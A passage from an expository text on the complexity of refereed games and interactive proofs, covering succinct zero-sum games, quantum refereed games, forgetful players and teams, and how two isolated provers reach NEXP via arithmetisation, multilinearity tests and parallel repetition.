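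With N = 2^1000 and an error of 0.1, ln N is about 693, so the list needs 693/0.02, or about 35,000, messages and takes up roughly four megabytes. Doubling the message length doubles the number of entries, and halving the error quadruples it.

A referee can now turn a game with randomising provers into one with sealed messages. Each prover hands in a list of messages, and the referee averages the table's entries over all pairs and accepts if the average exceeds a threshold u. If the value of the game is clearly above u, the yes-prover has a list that scores above u against every single message, and therefore against every list. If the value is clearly below u, the no-prover has a list that keeps the average below u. So approximating the value to within a fixed additive error is in promise-S₂P, the version of S₂P in which the referee only has to be right on inputs that satisfy some promise,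 here that the value is not too close to u. The problem is also as hard as any in promise-S₂P, because the value of an S₂P game is always 1 or 0.

This result also determines what the referee can decide if it tosses coins and each prover sends one message, possibly chosen at random. Catalogues call this class RG(1), and *Class Description* places it between S₂P and PSPACE. Suppose each prover attaches a string of coin results to its message, and the referee adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying. If either prover picks its string at random, the sum is uniformly random, so the referee can use it in place of its own coins. The value of the resulting game is still at least 2/3 on yes-inputs and at most 1/3 on no-inputs. A circuit computes the verdict for each pair of messages, so a rough approximation of the value decides the question. RG(1) therefore equals S₂P, and Cai's theorem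 places it in ZPP^NP, which lies within PSPACE and is probably much smaller.

Finding the exact value is EXP-hard. To prove it, *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* encodes a circuit of AND and OR gates as a game. The yes-prover claims that a certain wire carries 1 or that it carries 0, and the no-prover chooses a check. For an OR gate with inputs u and v and output w, one check takes a point from the yes-prover for claiming that w carries 1 and gives it a point for claiming that u carries 1 or that v carries 1. Other checks penalise the yes-prover for making false claims about the circuit's input, claiming that the output is 0, or making claims about some wires more often than others.

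If the circuit outputs 1, the yes-prover can pick a wire at random and tell the truth about it, and the game has value 0. If the circuit outputs 0, the value is slightly negative. The yes-prover can still tell the truth about every wire except the last, which lowers its expected payoff by at most 1/m in a circuit with m wires. A computation table with 2^100 entries needs at least 2^100 wires, so the values in the two cases differ by at most 2^−100, and an approximation with error 0.1 can't distinguish them.

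### One round of private questions

Feige and Kilian proved that the class becomes PSPACE when the game has one round, in which the referee sends each prover one private question and then receives their answers. They called this class RG(1) because they counted rounds, while Gutoski and Wu (2012), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, count turns and call it RG(2).

To see why one round is enough for every problem in PSPACE, take a machine with 100 bits of memory. It has 2^100 possible states and may run for 2^100 steps, so a computation table with one row per step would be far too tall. A wide, shallow circuit can simulate the same run. It starts with a table that records, for every pair of states, whether the machine gets from the first to the second in at most one step. The next table records whether it does so in at most two steps, by checking whether there is a state c that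 the machine reaches from the first state in at most one step and from which it reaches the second in at most one more. Each further table doubles the number of steps, so 100 doublings cover the whole run. Each doubling takes one layer of AND gates and 100 layers of OR gates, which combine the 2^100 possible choices of c two at a time. The circuit therefore has about 10,100 layers.

With 10,100 layers, the referee can send its questions about all of them at once, without the rounds that Kol and Raz's protocol needs to narrow the dispute to a short stretch when there are 2^50 layers. The referee works out the first layer itself by simulating a single step of the machine, then checks the answers in order from there. Message length grows in proportion to the number of layers, so it stays polynomial for every problem in PSPACE.

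The converse requires estimating, in polynomial memory, the value of any one-round game. Linear programming does not directly help, because the programme has exponential size and no known method solves such programmes in so little space. Computing the value exactly is probably impossible in polynomial memory, since it is EXP-hard even when the referee asks the provers no questions. But an approximation is enough, because the value is either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. A machine can find this approximation by simulating repeated play.

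For each possible question, the no-prover keeps a set of weights on its answers, all equal at first. In each repetition, the yes-prover plays the best strategy against the current weights, and then each of the no-prover's answers loses weight according to how badly it did. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* uses this method, known as multiplicative weights, for its own games and quotes a theorem of Freund and Schapire about it. After T repetitions, the no-prover's average strategy is within 3√(ln A / T) of the best possible, where A is the number of possible answers. For 1,000-bit answers, about 624,000 repetitions guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The number of possible questions does not affect this bound, because the referee alone determines how often each one comes up, and the no-prover can adjust its weights for each question separately.

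Each repetition consists of enormous sums and comparisons, which a circuit can carry out by combining terms two at a time, so the whole calculation is a circuit of exponential size but polynomial depth. A machine with polynomial memory can evaluate it depth first, as in the search through an open game. In *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, Gutoski (2010) uses this approach and describes Feige and Kilian's original algorithm as a complicated forerunner of it. Their algorithm also searches for a good table of answer probabilities, but it guesses the entries and reads each one only once.

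### Quantum messages

In the quantum version of the one-turn game, each prover sends the referee a quantum state, and the referee measures the two states jointly to determine the winner. *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (Jain and Watrous, 2008) proved that the resulting class, QRG(1), lies in PSPACE. The proof also uses repeated play, with a matrix in place of the list of weights. For messages of 1,000 quantum bits and an error of 0.1, its formula gives about 8.9 million repetitions, each involving matrices with exponentially many entries. The class for the classical game lies much lower, in ZPP^NP, but *Complexity Limitations on One-turn Quantum Refereed Games* still gives PSPACE as the known upper bound for QRG(1). QRG(1) contains QMA, the analogue of NP in which the proof is a quantum state, and the corresponding class for no-answers.

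Gutoski and Wu proved that QRG(2), the class for one full round of quantum questions and answers, equals PSPACE, so it has the same power as its classical counterpart. Their algorithm covers a wider type of game, in which the referee exchanges any polynomial number of messages with the yes-prover and then with the no-prover. The algorithm represents the yes-prover's strategy by snapshots of the referee's quantum memory, one for each message. The snapshots of a real strategy must be consistent with one another, which makes the search difficult, so the algorithm allows inconsistent snapshots, penalizes each mismatch, and converts the result into a real strategy at the end.

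A quantum referee can benefit from finishing with one prover before turning to the other. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* considers two quantum circuits whose possible outputs either overlap or lie far apart. The yes-prover, who claims that they overlap, sends an input for each circuit. The referee runs one of the circuits, chosen at random, and gives the output to the no-prover, who must say which circuit produced it. If the outputs overlap, the yes-prover can choose inputs that make the two outputs identical, so the no-prover can only guess. If they lie far apart, a single measurement distinguishes them whatever the inputs, and the no-prover is almost always right. This problem is complete for quantum interactive proofs with one prover, which decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The game can therefore decide all of PSPACE, even though the yes-prover sends only one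 message and receives no question. Gutoski and Wu note that it is unknown whether a classical referee can do the same with this order of messages.

### Three turns or more

Gutoski and Wu's result also shows that a game can have many turns and stay in PSPACE. One example is a game in which the referee sends only random bits as its questions and uses no other coins. Its questions to one prover cannot depend on the other's answers, so it can hold the two conversations one after the other. With one prover, such a referee can decide everything that a referee with private coins can, but with two competing provers it is weaker unless PSPACE equals EXP.

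When the referee may use one prover's answers in its later questions to the other, the exact power of the games is unknown for every constant number of turns above two. Gutoski lists the question as open, and *Class Description* includes the question of whether the class equals PSPACE for every constant. The class contains PSPACE, because the referee can ignore the extra turns, and it is contained in EXP.

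The known methods fail for different reasons. Kol and Raz's protocol would have to spread an exponentially deep circuit over a fixed number of rounds. With two rounds and 2^50 layers, the referee would have to ask about 2^25 layers, or 34 million, in each round. With r rounds and 2^n layers, it would have to ask about 2^(n/r) layers in each round, which is exponential for any constant r. Repeated play fails because, from the second round on, how often a prover receives a certain question depends on its own earlier answer as well as on the referee, so it can no longer adjust its weights for each question separately. Gutoski's version of the method seems to work only for two turns, because it isn't clear how to keep the errors small enough in a longer game.

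## Players who cannot remember their own earlier answers

In the games for PSPACE and EXP, each prover remembers every question it has received and every answer it has given. A referee can decide more problems if the yes-prover forgets them, because that prover cannot adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

In one game, the yes-prover claims that some choice of values for the variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x = 1 or y = 0 or z = 1". The referee shows the prover a random clause, asks for the values of the clause's three variables one at a time, and accepts if they satisfy the clause. A prover with a memory always wins, even if the formula has no solution, because it can choose values to suit the clause. If the prover instead forgets the clause and its previous answers before each answer, and sees only the name of one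 variable, it can't give x different values in different clauses. Its answers therefore amount to a single fixed choice of values. If the formula consists of all eight possible clauses about x, y and z, every choice of values violates exactly one of them, so this prover wins with probability 7/8.

### Forgetful players and teams

Game theorists say such a player has imperfect recall. The referee could get the same effect by asking three separate provers, one for each variable, who want the same verdict but cannot talk to each other. In general, a team can replace a forgetful player if it has one member for each turn and each member sees exactly what the player would still remember at that point. A forgetful player can also replace a team by answering for each member in turn and forgetting whatever that member would not know. For example, one person could play both hands of a partnership in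 bridge by forgetting one hand whenever they look at the other. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), researchers have used this equivalence to study the complexity of bridge bidding. Gutoski also uses it to treat a contest between two teams of isolated provers as a game between two forgetful players.

Designers sometimes make programs forget on purpose. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em poker at a superhuman level. These programs ignored unimportant details of earlier play, which left room for a more detailed model of the current position. Several copies of one AI system also behave like a single forgetful agent if no copy knows what the others have just seen.

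### What each side remembers

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, asked how the power of a refereed game depends on what the players know and remember. Every move goes through the referee, which decides what to tell each player about the state of the game. A player with imperfect recall may have to act with partial information, or none, about the earlier rounds. Before the game starts, each player draws a complete plan at random from a distribution of its choice, and it remembers and follows this plan even if it forgets the earlier rounds.

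The table gives the resulting classes for games with polynomially many rounds. Feigenbaum reports the equalities in her survey, and Gutoski states the two bounds for games where both sides forget.

| Yes-prover | No-prover | Class | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees every move | sees every move | PSPACE | equal |
| remembers all it has seen | remembers all it has seen | EXP | equal |
| forgets | sees every move, or remembers all it has seen | NEXP | equal |
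| sees every move, or remembers all it has seen | forgets | coNEXP | equal |
| forgets | forgets | contains EXP^NP, lies within Σ₂EXP ∩ Π₂EXP | bounds only |

The equalities hold both for games with a clear gap between yes-inputs and no-inputs and for exact games, which have none.

When only the yes-prover forgets, the class contains NEXP because the referee can ignore the no-prover and use the yes-prover as two isolated provers. Two isolated provers can prove every claim in NEXP, as the next section explains.

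The class is contained in NEXP because a nondeterministic machine can guess a good strategy for the yes-prover and check it in exponential time. The yes-prover may spread its probability over a doubly exponential number of plans, which would take too long to write down, but Lipton and Young's sampling argument shows that a much shorter list of plans is nearly as good. In the ten-round game with one-bit messages, where the no-prover has 2^2046 plans, the yes-prover can choose uniformly from a list of about 71,000 plans and come within 0.1 of the optimum against every no-prover plan. In a game of polynomial length, the list has at most exponential size. Since the no-prover remembers everything, the machine can find the no-prover's best reply to the list by working backwards through the game tree.

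Exact games allow no sampling error. The yes-prover's best mixed strategy is instead the solution of a linear programme with roughly one constraint for each sequence of questions and answers that the no-prover can go through. Such a programme has an optimal solution that uses no more plans than there are constraints, so exact games can also be solved in exponential time.

### When both provers forget

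EXP^NP contains both NEXP and coNEXP, so a referee with two forgetful provers can decide every problem that a referee with one can. One of the hardest problems in EXP^NP concerns a satisfiable formula that has exponentially many variables and is described by a small circuit. The problem is to find the value of the last variable in the solution that comes first in dictionary order.

The two provers disagree about this value. Each claims to hold the solution that comes first in dictionary order, and the referee has to find the first variable on which their claimed solutions differ. If one begins 0110 and the other begins 0101, they first differ at the third variable. The second comes earlier, so its prover wins, provided both really are solutions. The liar cannot win this comparison with a real solution, because the honest prover holds the earliest one.

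With 2^100 variables, the referee can find the first difference between the provers' solutions in 100 steps using low-degree extensions. It labels each variable with 100 bits, and each prover has a polynomial in 100 coordinates that agrees with its solution at these labels. To compare the first halves, the referee sets the first coordinate to 0, picks random field elements for the other 99, and asks both provers for the value of their polynomial at that point. If the values differ, the halves differ, and the referee continues in the first half. Otherwise the halves are very probably the same, and it moves on to the second half. In a field of a million elements, a comparison misses a difference with probability below 1/10,000, so the 100 comparisons add an error of at most about 1%.

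The referee must also check that each prover's answers come from one polynomial and that the polynomial's values satisfy the formula. It can do this because a forgetful prover must answer like a fixed table, or, as *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* puts it, like an oracle. A prover that remembered the questions could keep changing the part of its solution that the referee had not yet compared.

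The upper bound again uses sampling. Σ₂EXP contains the questions of the form "is there an exponentially long y such that every exponentially long z passes a given exponential-time test?" Here y is a list of plans for the yes-prover and z is a plan for the no-prover. Π₂EXP contains the questions in which "every" comes first. Because both provers draw their plans at random, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, so it doesn't matter which commits first, and the class lies in both Σ₂EXP and Π₂EXP.

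We can tighten this bound by having both provers send their lists at the same time. The game then has sealed messages of exponential length, and Cai's theorem, scaled up by one exponential, puts it in the exponential-time version of ZPP^NP. The lower bound, EXP^NP, is the deterministic version of that class.

### Why the linear programme fails

The sequence form requires perfect recall, so it does not give a small linear programme for a forgetful player. We can still write a linear programme with one variable for each complete plan, but it is usually far too large. For a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the clause game described above has a tree of only 15,001 positions, but the prover has 2^100 plans.

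A clever encoding is unlikely to avoid this difficulty. The prover can win the clause game with certainty exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding what a forgetful player can guarantee would also decide satisfiability. Koller and Megiddo proved NP-hardness with a reduction of this kind, and they also showed that the problem becomes even harder when both players forget. Tewolde and colleagues note that even approximating what the player can guarantee within any constant error below 1/8 is NP-hard. If each clause has three different variables, random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, and Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once.

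These results measure difficulty by the size of the game tree. A refereed game has an exponentially large tree, so a problem that is NP-complete for an explicit tree leads to NEXP for refereed games.

The difficulty also depends on what the player forgets. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) studies games in which all forgetting can be traced back to the player's own earlier moves. Finding a best reply to a fixed opponent takes polynomial time in these games but is NP-hard for forgetful players in general. A best reply does not need to be randomised, and a player who follows a fixed plan can work out its earlier moves from the plan. The clause game is hard because the player cannot work out from its plan which clause the referee showed it. If the player has to randomise to protect itself against an opponent, it can no longer work out its earlier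 moves from its plan, and finding the best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard even in A-loss recall games.

### Rock-paper-scissors in teams

A forgetful player who keeps its plan is like a team whose members can agree on a random plan before the game. Without such an agreement, there may be no stable way to play. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, with a protocol that questions separate copies of a debater. Their example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. A team loses if its members choose different moves, and teammates cannot coordinate secretly.

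A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the game is a draw if both teams mismatch. If the members of one team choose their moves independently and uniformly at random, and the other team always plays rock, the random team matches with probability 1/3. When it matches, it wins, draws and loses equally often. It mismatches with probability 2/3 and loses each time, so its average payoff is −2/3. If its members shared a secret random choice, they would always match and earn 0 on average against any team that also matches, and more against a team that doesn't.

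With independent coins, the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither team would want to deviate. The rules are the same for both teams, so in an equilibrium each team's strategy would guarantee it a payoff of at least 0, but no strategy does. Two members with independent coins can match every time only by always playing the same fixed move, which the opponents can beat every time. Otherwise they mismatch with some probability m above 0. Averaged over three possible opponents, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, the team earns 0 from its matched moves and loses m from its mismatches. At least one of these opponents therefore holds the team to −m or less.

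The uniform strategy isn't the safest. If each member of a team independently plays rock with probability √2 − 1 (about 0.414) and paper otherwise, the team guarantees itself 5 − 4√2 (about −0.657), the most that any independent strategy can guarantee. The same is true of the other team, so the most one team can guarantee itself is about 1.31 below the least the other can hold it to. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when this gap is zero, whatever kind of strategies the rules allow.

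### Mixed and behaviour strategies

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a random choice of a complete plan, while a behaviour strategy uses separate coin tosses at each decision. A player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either, but a forgetful player often does better with a mixed strategy, just as a rock-paper-scissors team does better with a shared coin. Feigenbaum's games use mixed strategies, so they always have an equilibrium.

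Forgetting can also make a behaviour strategy better than any plan chosen in advance. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a one-player game in which the player chooses left or right three times and can't tell which choice it is making. The player loses 2 points for three lefts, 1 point for three rights, and nothing for any other combination. Because the three situations look the same, a plan must give the same move for all of them, so it loses at least 1 point. A player who randomizes each choice independently, going left with probability √2 − 1, loses only about 0.34 points on average. For a team, this corresponds to members who don't know which member they are.

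Tewolde and colleagues show that a game can lack an equilibrium even if only one player forgets. In their penalty shoot-out, the shooter chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and fails if the two choices differ. The shooter can guarantee a payoff of 0, but the goalkeeper cannot hold the shooter below 1. The paper excludes mixed strategies because a plan that coordinates the two choices would be a form of memory.

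### Finding out whether an equilibrium exists

Deciding whether a game between forgetful players has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is NP-hard, even without chance moves. Hansen and colleagues prove this with a game in which Player 1 names a clause of a formula twice, without remembering the first choice the second time, and pays a large penalty if the two differ. Player 2 then gives values for the clause's variables one at a time, forgetting the clause and earlier answers, and Player 1 wins a point if the values don't satisfy the clause. If the formula has a solution, the game has an equilibrium in which Player 2 plays that solution and Player 1 names the same clause twice. If it has none, the game has no equilibrium, because Player 1 would have to vary the clause to stop Player 2 from predicting it, but can't do so without risking the penalty.

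Tewolde and colleagues studied the problem of distinguishing games that have an equilibrium from those in which some player can always gain at least ε by deviating. They showed that it is complete for Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for two-player zero-sum games. Without the margin ε, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Polynomials appear because the probabilities of separate choices multiply under a behaviour strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the chance that both members play rock is the product of their individual probabilities of playing it.

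Because equilibria may not exist and are hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues also study a weaker condition, in which no player can gain by changing a single decision while all other decisions, including their own, stay fixed. In a team, this means each member plays a best reply to everyone else, including teammates. Such an equilibrium always exists if no player can pass through the same situation twice, as in a team whose members know which member they are. Finding one approximately is complete for the class PPAD, which also contains the problem of finding an ordinary equilibrium in a game with perfect recall.

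Strategies that meet the condition may still have a poor payoff. Suppose two partners earn 100 points if both choose right, 1 point if both choose left, and nothing for a mismatch. Both choosing left meets the condition, because neither gains by switching alone. In the rock-paper-scissors game, all four players choosing at random also meets it. A pair would then gain 2/3 per game by switching to rock together, but neither member would gain by switching alone.

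## How isolated cooperating provers reach NEXP

Police question two suspects in separate rooms about a bank robbery. If the suspects are lying, their answers will probably differ on some detail they forgot to agree on. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser point out in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the separation also helps innocent suspects, because matching answers given separately are better evidence than a joint statement.

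In the multi-prover interactive proofs of Ben-Or and colleagues, all the provers know the input x. Before the questioning, they may agree on any strategy and share a list of random bits. Once it starts, no prover can send a message to another or see another's conversation with the referee. The referee must meet two conditions:

- If x is in L, some provers make the referee accept with probability at least 2/3.
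- If x is not in L, no provers make the referee accept with probability above 1/3.

All the provers argue for yes, so on a no-input they may all be lying, and the referee has to rely on their inability to coordinate.

If the referee questions one prover only after the other has answered, the first prover could also send the second a message through how long it takes to answer. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, suggest a timetable that fixes the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance. This timetable does not change the class of problems that the referee can decide.

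### Sealing a bit

One of Ben-Or and colleagues' protocols lets isolated provers commit to a bit m in a single exchange and reveal it later. With one prover, this requires an unproven cryptographic assumption. Two provers can instead share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The referee sends the first prover a random bit c, and the prover replies with the remainder after dividing r + m by 3 if c = 0, or 2r + m by 3 if c = 1. Whatever m is, the reply is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so the referee learns nothing about m. To reveal the bit, the second prover sends r, and the referee works out m.

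Suppose r = 0 and m = 0, so the reply was 0. To convince the verifier that m was 1, the second prover would have to give r = 2 if c = 0 and r = 1 if c = 1. It doesn't know c, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. Committing to the same bit 20 times reduces this to about one in a million. If the first prover could tell the second what c was, the second could reveal either bit.

### A table that cannot adapt

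Fortnow and colleagues proved that isolated provers are exactly as powerful as an oracle, a fixed table of answers that the referee can consult anywhere but has no reason to trust. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but each entry in the table stays the same whichever other entries the referee reads.

A table can replace any group of provers. For each question, the referee looks up the prover's reply under the prover's name, the round, and everything that prover has heard so far.

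Replacing a table with provers is harder, because a prover can remember earlier questions. In Fortnow and colleagues' protocol, the referee puts each question to a group of provers picked at random from a large pool, and rejects unless they all give the same answer. Babai and colleagues need only two provers. The referee asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, picked at random, and rejects if the two answers differ.

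The second prover hears one question per run, so its answer can depend only on that question and on what the provers arranged beforehand. Its strategy for the run is therefore a table listing an answer to each possible question. Suppose the referee asks the first prover 50 questions and, on a no-input, would almost surely reject the answers from any table. If the first prover's answers all match the second prover's table, the referee almost surely rejects, and if any answer differs, the referee catches it with probability at least 1/50. Dishonest provers survive one run with probability at most about 0.98, and 230 runs in succession with probability at most 0.98^230, just under 1%. Honest provers who answer from the same correct table pass every run.

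The argument still works if the referee's later questions depend on the first prover's earlier answers. The provers may also talk between runs, because the bound holds for any tables they bring to the next run and the referee tosses fresh coins each time. If they could talk during a run, the first prover could pass on its answers and the second could repeat them. The check would then never fail, and two provers would be no more powerful than one. The check would also be useless if the first prover knew only which question the referee had saved for the second, because it could answer that question from the table and lie on the other 49.

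Ben-Or and colleagues use a similar check to replace any number of provers with two. The referee sends all its coin results to the first prover, who writes out the conversation each original prover would have had. The referee then picks one of the original provers at random and replays its conversation with the second prover, one message at a time. With ten original provers, a false set of conversations fails the check with probability at least 1/10, so 44 runs reduce the error to about 1% or less.

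### The upper bound

The equivalence with a table implies that multi-prover proofs cannot go beyond NEXP. Suppose the referee tosses at most 20 coins and asks the table questions of at most 20 bits. There are 2,097,151 possible questions, including the empty one. A nondeterministic machine guesses a one-bit answer to each of them, runs the referee on all 1,048,576 coin sequences, and accepts if more than half of the runs accept. When questions and coin sequences have polynomial length, there are at most exponentially many of each, so the machine runs in nondeterministic exponential time.

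The depth-first search that puts single-prover proofs in PSPACE doesn't work here. A prover's table must give the same answer to a question wherever it comes up in the tree, and a table of exponential size does not fit in polynomial memory.

### An exponentially long assignment

Babai and colleagues proved the converse, that two isolated provers can prove every claim in NEXP. They designed the proof for a referee with one prover and one untrusted table, then replaced the table with a second prover as above.

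For a problem in NEXP, an exponentially long logical formula can express that the proof-checking machine's computation table is correct and ends in acceptance. Suppose the formula has 2^100 variables and each clause contains three of them. A 100-bit label identifies each variable. A clause can then be written in 303 bits, with three labels and three bits that mark which variables it negates, so there are 2^303 possible clauses. A quick test determines whether a given clause belongs to the formula. The input is a yes-input exactly when some assignment A of 0s and 1s to the variables satisfies every clause.

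If the table contains A, the referee can check any clause with three questions. But A may violate only one of a huge number of clauses, and a million random checks would almost certainly miss it. The referee therefore needs a way to check all the clauses at once.

### One sum for all the clauses

Arithmetisation provides such a way. The clause "x = 1 or y = 0 or z = 1" fails when (1 − x) · y · (1 − z) is 1 and holds when it is 0. Babai and colleagues construct a similar expression f for the statement "this clause is not in the formula, or A satisfies it". Its variables are the 303 bits of the clause, some auxiliary bits that record the test of whether the clause is in the formula, and the three values of A. f is 0 where the statement holds and 1 where it fails.

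Let a be the value of A for the first variable of the clause. The referee must check whether f² + (a(a − 1))², summed over all settings of the bits, equals 0. A sum of squares of whole numbers is 0 only if every square is 0. The first square is 0 everywhere only if A violates no clause, and the second is 0 everywhere only if every value of A is 0 or 1.

This step fails in a finite field, where nonzero squares can sum to 0, as 10² + 1² does in the field of 101 elements. To work in a finite field, Babai and colleagues use the terms that should be 0 as the coefficients of a polynomial in one variable and have the prover show that this polynomial is 0 at a random point. If there are 2^m terms and the field has more than 2^(m+1) elements, a polynomial with at least one nonzero coefficient is 0 at fewer than half of the points.

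The prover uses the method from the game for EXP, which removes one variable per round, to convince the referee that the sum is 0. If the sum runs over 1,000 bits, then after 1,000 rounds the claim is about the expression's value at a single point, whose 1,000 coordinates the referee drew at random. If the expression has degree at most 10 in each variable and the referee draws each coordinate from the whole numbers below 100 million, a false claim turns into a true one during these rounds with probability at most 10 · 1,000 / 100,000,000, or 0.01%.

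To check the final claim, the referee needs the values of A at three points whose coordinates are large random numbers instead of bits. An assignment is not defined at such points, so the table has to contain an extension of A.

### The multilinear extension

Babai and colleagues use the simplest low-degree extension, which is linear in each variable separately. Suppose the labels have two bits, and A is 1 for the labels 00, 10 and 11 and 0 for the label 01. The extension weights each value by a product that is 1 at its own label and 0 at the others:

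1 · (1 − x)(1 − y) + 0 · (1 − x)y + 1 · x(1 − y) + 1 · xy = 1 − y + xy

The extension's value at x = 3 and y = 5 is 11. Every assignment has exactly one such extension. For labels of 100 bits and coordinates below 100 million, its values have fewer than 2,800 bits, so the referee can read and multiply them.

On a yes-input, the table contains the extension of a satisfying assignment, and the referee reads its values at the three random points. If the table is fixed, a liar who still has a false claim after the last round cannot make the values fit that claim. A liar who could choose the three values after hearing the points could make them fit. For instance, to make (1 − a) · b · (1 − c) equal 7, it would answer a = 0, b = 7 and c = 0. In the version with two provers, the first prover hears all three points and can give such answers, but the second prover does not know which claim the answers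 must fit. As long as the provers cannot communicate, the consistency check between them therefore exposes the liar.

### Testing that the table is multilinear

A dishonest table may hold arbitrary numbers instead of the extension of an assignment. The argument that a false claim almost never becomes true works only for polynomials of low degree, so the referee tests the table for low degree before checking the sum.

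A function is multilinear exactly when it is linear along every line parallel to an axis. For example, 1 − y + xy becomes 1 + 2y on the line x = 3. The referee picks random lines parallel to each axis, asks for the table's values at random points on each line, and rejects if the values do not fit a linear function.

A dishonest prover who received the questions about one line together could make up a linear function for that line and an incompatible one for the next. The second prover receives only one point. With 100 coordinates, that point lies on 100 lines, one along each coordinate, and the prover doesn't know which of them the referee is testing, so it has to give a value that suits them all. If the provers could talk, the second prover would learn the line, and passing the test would prove nothing about the function as a whole.

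The hard part of the proof is showing that a table that is nearly linear on most lines is close to a single multilinear function. Babai and colleagues build this function one dimension at a time. If the table agrees well with multilinear functions on two parallel slices of the space, linear interpolation between the slices gives a multilinear function for the whole space. The errors grow with each step, and after 100 steps they could become too large for the proof to work.

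A second argument reduces the error again. Suppose the table agrees with a multilinear function g on at least half of the points, and call the other points bad. Two different linear functions on a line agree at no more than one point, so a line on which the table is nearly linear must consist almost entirely of good points or almost entirely of bad ones. But any set containing at most half of the points has many neighbours along the lines, at least 1/200 of its own size when there are 100 coordinates. A large set of bad points would therefore create many lines that mix good and bad points, which the test has ruled out. So there are few bad points, and the next step starts from a small error.

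When points have 100 coordinates, each below 100 million, we can be nearly 99% confident that a table that passes the test agrees with a multilinear function on more than 99% of points. Each of the three values the referee reads at the end is then wrong with probability below 1%, which raises the chance of accepting a false claim by at most 3%.

The test takes polynomial time, but the constants in the proof are enormous. For this confidence, the referee needs about 8 × 10^18 questions, far fewer than the formula's 2^100 (about 10^30) variables. For labels of ten bits, it needs about eight trillion questions, although the formula has only 1,024 variables. Since the second prover checks only one question per run, the consistency check would then need trillions of runs. Mario Szegedy soon found a more efficient test. *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, by Feige, Goldwasser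 and colleagues, also proves that the multilinearity test is correct, and uses multi-prover proofs to show that even roughly estimating the size of the largest fully connected group of nodes in a network is hard.

### How firm the result is

Together, the two bounds show that the problems with multi-prover proofs are exactly those in NEXP. A referee without coins can decide only problems in NP, even with many provers, and NP differs from NEXP, so coins provably increase the referee's power. Since NEXP also differs from P, some problems with multi-prover proofs cannot be solved in deterministic polynomial time. Whether this is also true of single-prover proofs is open, because nobody has shown that P differs from PSPACE. Babai and colleagues caution that nobody has ruled out the possibility that a machine with coins could solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time.

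Before this proof, there was evidence that the provers were much weaker. Fortnow and colleagues had constructed a black box such that, if the referee, the provers and all other machines may consult it, some problems in coNP have no multi-prover proof. (The class coNP is NP with the yes and no answers exchanged.) A proof that treats computations as sealed units would work equally well with any black box added, so no such proof could have shown that the provers reach NEXP. Babai and colleagues' proof avoids this obstacle because arithmetisation uses the individual steps of a computation.

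### Two provers and one round

The protocol takes many rounds because the referee removes the variables of the sum one at a time, then repeats the whole process to reduce the error. Asking the questions of all the repetitions at once would save rounds, but the repetitions can then interfere with one another. Fortnow and colleagues at first claimed results that depended on asking the questions together, but withdrew them when they discovered this problem.

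Their counterexample is a small game. The referee sends a random bit a to the first prover and a random bit b to the second, and they reply with bits c and d. The provers win if exactly one of the statements "a or c is 1" and "b or d is 1" is true. Their best strategy wins with probability 1/2. When two independent copies run side by side, the provers can win both with probability 3/8, more than the 1/4 they would get by playing their best strategy separately in each. Each prover answers 0, 0 if both its bits are 0, and otherwise answers 1, 1. They then win both games exactly when one of them has received two 0s and the other hasn't. This doesn't raise their chance of winning either game, but it makes them win or lose both together.

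Parallel repetition reduces the provers' chance of winning, but more slowly than if the copies were independent. According to *A Two-Prover One-Round Game with Strong Soundness* (2013), if the provers win one game with probability 1 − α, they win k parallel copies with probability at most (1 − α³)^(ck) for some constant c.

Feige and Lovász (1992), in *Two-Prover One-Round Proof Systems*, reached one round by a different route, which Feige and Kilian (1994), in *Two Prover Protocols*, describe. They start from a referee that consults a table and chooses all its questions in advance. The consistency check with one random question is weak because a liar can change a single answer in 50. The new protocol therefore works with the multilinear extension of the table, in which any change shows up at nearly every point. It has three steps:

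1. The referee draws a random line through the point for each of its questions. It sends the first prover all the lines and questions, and the second prover one random point from each line.
2. For each line, the first prover returns a polynomial that gives the values of the extension along the whole line. The second prover returns the value at each of its points.
3. The referee checks that each polynomial has the right value at the second prover's point. It then reads the answers to its original questions from the polynomials and accepts if the original referee would have accepted them.

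This is the same secret-point test used in the game for EXP, and the first prover could defeat it with the same trick if it learned the second prover's points. The second prover sees points that look uniformly random, so it can't tell which questions the referee needs answered.

For 50 questions of 100 bits, the field must have more than 2^900 elements. Each polynomial has up to 101 coefficients, so the first prover's reply is about 570 kilobytes. If the provers could fool the original referee with probability at most 2^−40, they can fool the new one with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* confirms that two provers and one round suffice for all of NEXP, even if honest provers must always succeed and dishonest provers may succeed only with exponentially small probability.

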